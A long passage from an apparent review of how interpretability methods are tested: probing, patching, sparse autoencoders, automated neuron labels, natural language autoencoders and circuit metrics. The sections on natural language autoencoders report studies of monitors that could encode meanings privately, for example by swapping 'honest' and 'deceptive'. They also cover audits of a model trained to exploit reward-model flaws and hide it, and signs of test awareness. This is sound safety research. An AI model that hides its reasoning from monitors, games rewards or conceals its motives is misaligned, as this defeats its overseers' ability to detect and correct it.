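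Parts of speech pass the test convincingly, because removing random directions did little harm. Grammatical relations are a doubtful case, although Elazar and colleagues count them as important too. Removing 738 random directions alone lowered accuracy to 12%, so only about five percentage points of the loss are specific to grammatical relations.

The negative result also has limits. BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also have used the boundaries in an earlier layer. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and in the bird experiments the probe did not find everything.

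### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Removal shows that something matters without showing that the network represents it separately. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test for that. Suppose someone claims that a certain direction in a model's activations carries a city's country. The researchers let the model process "Paris is in the country of" and patch that direction with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to Japan. They then make the same patch in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. Two rates summarise the results:

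Cause = share of prompts about the country where the answer changes to Tokyo's

Iso = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays as it was

The final score is their average. The dataset has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations, and the test uses either entities or prompts that the method has not met before. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

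| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on several attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Making no edit scores about 50. The SAE scored slightly below that baseline, and the probe's directions roughly matched it. DAS, which learns a direction by trying patches and keeping what produces the desired answer, did better. The best version of DAS was also trained to leave other attributes unchanged, which is what the test rewards.

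Some attributes were hard to separate. With ordinary DAS, patching the direction for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time, though training on several attributes mostly fixed this. Country and language stayed entangled under all five methods that learn from labels. The methods may be too weak, or the model may have no separate representation of a city's country. It is also debatable whether a change of language is a fault, since people in Paris might well speak Japanese if the city were in Japan.

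RAVEL has since become part of larger benchmarks. *MIB* (2025) uses its questions on country, continent and language. *SAEBench* (2025) uses it to score SAEs, and trains a mask to select which units to move from one city to the other.

### Can a patch create the effect it is meant to find?

RAVEL assumes that if patching a direction changes the answer, the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can be false. Patching along a direction v of length 1, from run A into run B, means

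new activation = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For input x, its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

When the network processes 1, its three numbers are (1, 0, 1), and we can patch in values from a run on 5. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, because that number carries the signal. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The patch uses that variation to change the second number, which does affect the output but is 0 on every unpatched run. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the input.

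Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that names Mary and John and then has John hand some milk to somebody, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and another inside an MLP layer that the earlier work had found contributed little to the task. The MLP layer expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and compresses it to 768 again. This compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so they could remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and patch again. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone on average.

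| What they patched | Inside the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have roughly the same effect. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the part removed there was what three important attention heads cannot read. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the patched direction that should not matter, and patching the whole layer has no such effect. DAS still found effective directions after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer learned.

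Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that good explanations also fail the test. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third number is the right answer, but removing its disconnected part and patching again gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

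That figure depends on a choice of scale. The patching formula calls for a direction of length 1, but Wu and colleagues left the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it removes the failure, although they stated that it would make the failure worse. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the two runs differ along it by 4/√5, and each unit along it adds √5 to the output, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5. The misleading direction also passes when rescaled, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The copying network illustrates how the problem can arise, but it can't be used to establish whether the test detects the problem.

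Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The patch in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may mean nothing for any other fact.

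Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out or no signal at all. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation in layer after layer is implausible, but they concede that the answer depends on assuming that layers and attention heads are the right parts to divide a model into. In a rotated version of the copying network, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues consider the whole phenomenon an ordinary fact about geometry. The comparison with the whole layer is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses the direction in the MLP layer, but the patch does support the weaker claim that the layer could carry the information.

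Later work has turned from terminology to the conditions under which patches mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS and SAE reconstructions, all produced activations unlike those the network produces on its own. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and researchers cannot tell which has happened from the output alone. Training DAS to stay closer to natural activations reduced the difference in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) followed Makelov's advice to patch in the residual stream, and looked for groups of directions that vary independently rather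 than directions with large effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, traced much of the trouble to what DAS is rewarded for. Learned directions often change the output more than copying the whole activation does, and on one benchmark DAS scored a median of two to three times as high. Researchers had read this as a sign that the direction isolates the concept cleanly. But if one splits an activation into parts at right angles, then approximately

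effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

In one small model, the learned direction for a film review's sentiment had three times the effect of the whole activation just before the output, so the rest of that activation must push the answer back by about twice the whole activation's effect. Training DAS to match the whole activation's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. By this standard, even Makelov's good direction in the residual stream is somewhat inflated, with an effect of 141% against 124% for the whole activation. It may still be the right direction, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it is.

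### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If the directions in an SAE match the model's own concepts, a probe that uses a few of those directions should learn a new concept from less data, or lower-quality data, than a probe trained on the raw activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The tests covered ordinary conditions and four hard ones: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did best on some individual datasets. But when the researchers simulated a user who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, adding SAE probes to the options brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simple methods without an SAE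 achieved similar results.

In one of the tests that led Nanda's team at Google DeepMind away from SAEs, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary linear probes with probes on SAE units for detecting harmful requests. Some of the test requests were phrased unlike those in training. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A probe on a single SAE unit could not fit the training data, and probes on about 20 units fitted it but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE on conversations closed roughly half the gap.

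These comparisons are fair tests of how useful a method is, but they test only whether a concept can be read from the model. A plain probe can score higher by combining many weak clues that the model ignores, and an SAE unit that the model does use can score lower because it matches the researchers' definition of "harmful" imperfectly. RAVEL comes closer to testing whether the model uses a concept. The SAE did poorly there too, but it had only 16,384 units, which is small by later standards. Because random directions can match trained ones on probing scores, a good score for an SAE is unimpressive, and the score is a poor guide to what the SAE has or has not found.

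### Concepts without a name

Every test in this section starts from labels. A probe needs examples of the concept, TCAV needs pictures of it, amnesic probing needs labels for the property to be deleted, and RAVEL needs the right answer for every city. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish looking for the parts of a network that match a known concept from working out what a known part stands for. They expect working out what a part stands for to matter most where models outperform people. A network that predicts protein shapes, which no person can do from the sequence alone, probably relies on concepts that biologists have no word for.

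Suppose an SAE unit in the X-ray classifier responds to something that no radiologist recognises. Researchers can still ablate it to see which diagnoses change, and check whether SAEs trained with other seeds contain a similar unit. These tests can show that the classifier uses the unit, but not what the unit represents, because nobody can say which X-rays should activate it. Using the unit's own activity as the label would be circular, since a probe trained on those labels would succeed whatever the unit represented. Researchers also cannot compute the Iso half of RAVEL's score, because it requires a list of the things that should stay the same.

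Methods that search for concepts without labels still tend to need labels to check what they find. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* finds groups of directions without labels, but it relies partly on people inspecting the results to guard against misleading patches, and such inspection favours concepts that people already have. No accepted test yet separates a real but unfamiliar concept from a meaningless direction that happens to affect the output.

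## Whether a written description of an internal unit is true

People who use interpretability research mostly read descriptions of units, such as "chest drain detector", which a person wrote after looking at the inputs that activate the unit most. A large model has too many units for people to describe them all by hand, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. First, an explainer model is given some text, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description (summarised in Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). A model given only the description then estimates the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the estimated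 and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, though scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the neurons' responses. Only about 1,700 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Even a high score is hard to interpret, since descriptions of units from random networks can score about as well.

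### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 passages, 500 of them legal, and the 20 passages that activate a unit most are all legal. The researcher labels the unit "legal text". Two very different units could have produced that result:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal passages that activate it | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Other passages that activate it | 0 | 1,800, all weakly |
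| Precision of the label | 10% | 90% |
| Recall of the label | 100% | 20% |

The label amounts to a prediction that the unit is active on all legal passages and no others. Precision and recall measure the two ways this can go wrong:

precision = (legal passages that activate the unit) / (all legal passages)

recall = (legal passages that activate the unit) / (all passages that activate the unit)

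Unit A may respond to one phrase that is common in contracts. Unit B may respond to formal prose in general, with legal prose as the extreme case. The top 20 passages cannot reveal either mistake. (Papers that treat the unit as a detector of legal text, and not the label as a predictor of the unit, swap the two names.)

The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

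Recall is 0.18 for unit A and 0.33 for unit B. Unit B's recall could rise to 1.0 if weak activations were not counted, so a recall score means little unless the activation threshold is reported with it.

### One neuron, three meanings

Top examples can also mislead because they depend on the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date, and in novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently described the neuron by one pattern and missed the other two.

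Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a special meaning. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four collections.

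Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. The study covers 25 neurons and 33 random directions in one model, which is enough to discredit the method but not to estimate how often it misleads in newer models. The researchers recommend testing every description on several datasets.

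### Testing for both kinds of error

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the GPT-4 descriptions more strictly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had another language model list words or phrases that fit each description, then put these into sentences to test whether they activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words or phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the description.

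The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions assigned to random neurons had an F1 score of 0, compared with 0.56 for descriptions paired with their own neurons, so the descriptions contained some information. The test was harsh in counting any activation above zero as active.

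The original score missed these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. They used ten per neuron, five with very high activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

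The wrong label would almost always get a perfect score. Its precision on a test with equal numbers of both years would be 50%.

Some descriptions are too vague to test. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One description, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves it unclear whether the unit should respond to 1995.

The same team also tested whether the neurons had the effects implied by their descriptions. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, patching in its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. No single neuron they patched changed the model's behaviour in this way, so they patched groups. Groups chosen using their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as random groups on most tasks. Groups chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did far better.

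GPT-4 had been asked only what activates a neuron, and a description can be right about that even if the neuron has no effect alone. But the last comparison shows that some neurons did jointly affect the answer, and that they could be found by simple correlation but not from the descriptions. Using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Checking the scores themselves

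Researchers have scored descriptions in many ways, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures. Its example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad but gets a perfect score for recall, while "dog" is too narrow but gets a perfect score for precision. Asking people whether a label fits the images that most activate a neuron is probably the most common test, and it measures only recall.

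They turned this into two checks on any measure. The first randomly deletes half of a correct set of labels, as if the description were too narrow. The second adds wrong labels, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

Mean activation difference shows how a reasonable-looking measure can fail. It subtracts a unit's average activation on unlabelled inputs from its average on labelled ones. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on all 500 legal passages and 0 on the other 9,500, so that the correct labels score 1. After half the labels are deleted, the average is still 1 on the 250 labelled passages and has risen only to 250/9,750 on the rest:

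1 − 250/9,750 ≈ 0.97

A description that misses half of what activates the unit loses less than 3% of its score, and the loss is smaller for rarer concepts.

Five measures passed both checks: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either) and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Correlation failed when computed on a mixture of top and random passages, as in the original GPT-4 study. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum for any measure. The checks cover only descriptions of what activates a unit, not of its effects.

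### Feature absorption

A unit in an SAE can have a label that looks right on every example, yet fail to activate on a whole category it should cover. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption in 2024, and Barez and colleagues list it among the known failures of SAEs. It results from training an SAE to use as few active units as possible.

Suppose a language model represents legal text by a direction a and court judgments by a direction b, both of length 1 and at right angles. Every judgment is also legal text, so the activation h is a for a contract and a + b for a judgment. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs two active units for a judgment. It can manage with one if the second unit's direction becomes a + b and the first unit switches off whenever b is present:

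activity of the "legal text" unit = a · h − b · h

This is 1 for a contract and 1 − 1 = 0 for a judgment. The SAE still reconstructs both activations perfectly and now uses fewer units, so training favours the change.

Everything that activates the first unit is still legal text, so recall is 100% and the top examples look faultless. The unit misses judgments, so if they make up 100 of the 500 legal passages, precision is 80%, which most people would accept. But a monitor built on the unit would overlook every judgment. Looking only at what activates the unit cannot reveal this gap. Finding it requires collecting legal texts of each kind independently and checking each kind separately, or training a probe for legal text and studying the passages where only the probe responds.

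A unit in a TopK SAE can also become inactive for a more mechanical reason. If it ranks just above the cutoff for staying active, it can drop out when another unit overtakes it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found in tests with reworded texts that the units closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Testing a description only on strong activations would not reveal this either.

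### From activation to text and back

A newer method describes a whole activation at once, without splitting it into units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study, and works as follows:

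1. The original model reads some text, and researchers record its activation h at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes four or five short snippets of text, z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
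4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller distance.

Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries that Claude wrote after imagining what a language model would attend to in each passage. A penalty then limits how far the verbaliser drifts from the style of those summaries. Explained variance starts at about 0.3–0.4 and reaches 0.6–0.8.

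NLAs are attractive because nobody has to supply labels or a list of concepts. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. That led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers left in the original language.

### Why a false sentence can reconstruct well

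Nothing in the training compares the text with the truth. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can make up for this. Let π be any reversible rule for swapping words, such as exchanging "honest" and "deceptive" everywhere. If the verbaliser applies π to its text and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, then

ĥ = reconstructor(π⁻¹(π(z))) = reconstructor(z)

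The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a person reading the text now learns the opposite of what it used to mean.

Only experiments can show whether trained NLAs develop such private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled them and translated them into French, and explained variance fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. These tests would not detect a consistent swap of meanings, though, because if an NLA used "deceptive" to mean something else, the French translation would be wrong in the same way.

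A better check is to give the text to a second reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with small artificial models whose correct descriptions were known. All five standard training runs had produced false wording that the original reconstructor relied on but the independent one mostly could not use. The evidence from the larger NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in an NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in one for Qwen2.5-7B.

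Reconstruction can also succeed without any code if the text gets the general topic right and the reconstructor doesn't use the details. Dingeto replaced single claims in the texts of a published NLA for Qwen with false alternatives. The replacement noticeably changed the reconstruction for about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be present, the same kind of test recovered it only 28% of the time. Even if the test missed 72% of the claims that matter, the true figure would be only about 7%.

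Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, deliberately tried to train a bad natural language autoencoder (NLA). They asked Claude for false summaries instead of honest ones, used them in the first stage of training, and then trained the NLA on reconstruction as usual. It reached an explained variance of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, but an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

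Both versions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may explain much of this. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, still reached 0.67. Training did remove useless text. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first eighth of training. So training for reconstruction removes useless text fairly reliably, but it has little effect on false statements that help reconstruction.

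Scoring a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it can also fail to reward a true description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which average to zero. The reconstructor's best guess is therefore no better than before, and the verbaliser is not rewarded for the information it gave.

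### What Anthropic checked, and what others found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs' descriptions contain invented claims, and they measured how often by having a model extract each claim about the input and compare it with the text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of those naming a person or other entity and 24% of those about details. The description of one text on Korean history named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify which individual claims were false.

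They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76–93% of claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet the NLAs' texts are evidently informative, since a judge who saw only the NLA's text could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

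These percentages may slightly exaggerate the problem, because a claim that is missing from the source text can still describe something the model inferred, such as the user's occupation. These are also the claims people most want from an NLA, and comparing them with the source text cannot show whether they are true.

For claims of that kind, Anthropic's researchers relied on other evidence. In one case, while Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's text at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation produced a line about a mouse or a house about half the time. But a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to mention mice regardless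 of what it had been planning.

A second experiment avoids that objection. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, and steering with the difference, made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the activation contains something about the reward that affects the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the experiment does not show what this is, because a belief about the reward and a simple record of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

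The same objection applies to signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. They became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, but this would happen whether the activations represent suspicion or only how artificial a prompt looks. The measure also missed some suspicions. In a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

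Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor that had an NLA but no access to the training data found this underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a real improvement, although the auditor still failed about six times in seven. It is weaker evidence that the NLA described the activations correctly, because the researchers had built the NLA from the misaligned model. The verbaliser's weights therefore contained what that model had learned about reward models, and some of the revealing text could have come from those weights. One could test this by feeding activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 to the same verbaliser and checking whether its output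 still mentions reward models.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of writing whatever helps to rebuild it. Like the verbaliser, it is a modified copy of the model under study, and its prompt contains a placeholder token. If r is the oracle's own activation at that token after its second layer, the oracle replaces r with

r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. This adds the direction of h at a strength that matches the oracle's own activations. The oracle then answers a question such as "What language is this text in?" It learns from examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions and the words just before or after the activation.

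An oracle's training rewards correct answers, so it does not have the NLA's basic problem. But researchers can only train it on questions they already know how to answer, and its accuracy may not carry over to other questions. The question can also hint at the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can guess "yes" from the question alone, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian was given no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. Their training recipe was simple, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording. Auditors use both oracles and NLAs, so they face both kinds of error.

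Denamganaï compared NLA texts with an oracle's answers. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in a detail or two. An AI judge then tried to pick the true account using only the text produced from an activation. The score is 0% if that text helps no more than text from an unrelated conversation, and 100% if the judge is always right. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with NLA texts, and 19% with an oracle's answers. A judge that could read the conversation scored 92–100%. The oracle received one general question and did not see the candidate accounts, so its score might have been higher with a more specific question.

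Anyone who has the conversation can check such details without an NLA or an oracle. The more important test concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation alone could not show. Denamganaï determined this by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and the judge learned little from the oracle's answers either. An omission from a written description is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks that information.

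## Testing claims about components and circuits

Researchers test a claim about what a component or circuit does by ablating or patching parts of the network and measuring how the output changes.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues score such claims with three ratios. They choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that call for it, and a measure of average performance on those inputs. For a component or circuit S,

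necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated) / (performance of the full network)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S ablated) / (performance of the full network)

specificity = |effect of ablating S on this behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on this behaviour and on a set of control behaviours)

The first two scores only make sense if the performance measure is zero when the behaviour is absent. With plain accuracy on a yes-or-no diagnosis, a classifier that drops from 90% to guessing at 50% gets a necessity score of only 1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.44, although the ablation destroyed the whole ability. Specificity depends on the list of controls. If ablating a unit lowers performance by 0.3 on collapsed lungs and by 0.05 on each of two other diagnoses, its specificity is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Adding four more diagnoses that each drop by 0.05 lowers the same unit's specificity to 0.5.

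Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random components of the same size. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

An older set of criteria comes from a 2023 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" in a sentence about Mary and John. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness meant that the circuit performs like the full model when everything else is ablated, which is close to sufficiency. The word usually means more than this, since a circuit can produce the model's output without computing it in the same way. Completeness meant that the circuit leaves out nothing relevant, which the researchers tested by removing the same parts from the circuit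 and the full model and checking that both changed alike. This is similar to necessity, because a complete circuit should leave nothing behind that can do the task. Minimality, which none of the three newer scores measures, meant that the circuit has no superfluous parts. The older criteria have no equivalent of specificity.

### When either of two components is enough

Suppose the X-ray classifier contains two drain detectors, A and B, and either one can raise the predicted probability all the way by itself. Count performance as 1 if the probability rises when a tube is present and 0 if it does not. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still works, so A's necessity is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Ablating everything except A also changes nothing, so A's sufficiency is 1/1 = 1. B gets the same scores. Ablating both brings performance to 0, so the pair scores 1 on both measures. The pattern is reversed if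 the classifier needs both detectors at once:

| | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A, if either detector is enough | 0 | 1 |
| A, if the classifier needs both | 1 | 0 |
| The pair, in both cases | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither detector matters. Another who looked for a sufficient circuit would find A, stop there, and report it as the drain circuit. The completeness test from 2023 would catch this second mistake, because with A removed from both, the supposed circuit scores 0 and the full network still scores 1.

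In some real networks, B is inactive until A is missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the hydra effect and counts it as a case of overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A backup component gets the same scores as a detector that is always active, because any test that removes A also switches the backup on. Researchers have to check B's activation on an ordinary run to tell the two apart.

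When Muhumuza and Kalenzi ablated their corner-watching head, the diagnoses hardly changed, which they attributed to this kind of redundancy. They would have good evidence for it if ablating a larger group of heads together did change the diagnoses in images with a text label. Finding such a group may be slow, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### How scores depend on the ablation

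Sufficiency also depends on how researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them;
- which value to put in place of the real one;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
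- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

For the task with Mary and John, the usual score compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

score = (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, with only the circuit intact) / (the same difference in the full model)

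The 2023 study reported a score of 87% when the activation of each component outside the circuit was replaced with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score rose well above 100%, which is worrying because this version fits the original claim best. Scores fell when they patched in activations from single sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

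A score of 100% is a perfect match, and a score above that is no better than one equally far below. It means that parts of the model outside the circuit normally weaken the preference, so the circuit is incomplete. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 7% to 348% for circuits that process ambiguous sentences.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2/2.25, or about 89%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. Real scores also vary widely between prompts, and a few in Miller's tests were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average and still fail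 on many individual prompts.

Knowing the program a network implements does not settle which ablation to use. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr had compiled from a known program. At each position, the program computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character. Patching in its value from another input has no effect, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes this information and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as correct and found that three automatic search methods, which relied on patching, failed to recover it. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods by the patching circuit instead, and adapted two of them to search for connections, all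 three recovered it perfectly.

A claim about a circuit depends on the ablation used to test it. If the ablation sets activations to zero, a circuit for the Mary and John task has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If it replaces them with their averages, the circuit only has to include what determines which name the model outputs. Both kinds of circuit are reasonable to study, but a paper that reports a circuit without its ablation leaves unclear which kind it found.

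### Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

Sufficiency tests a circuit as a block and says nothing about what each part represents. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests that too:

1. Write down which components matter and which property of the input each one represents.
2. Separate the network into all its paths from input to output, so that a component can get different replacement values on different paths.
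3. For each component that matters, pick another input at random that agrees on the relevant property, and patch in the component's activation from that input. For components that supposedly do not matter, use any input at all.
4. Check whether the network still performs as well as before.

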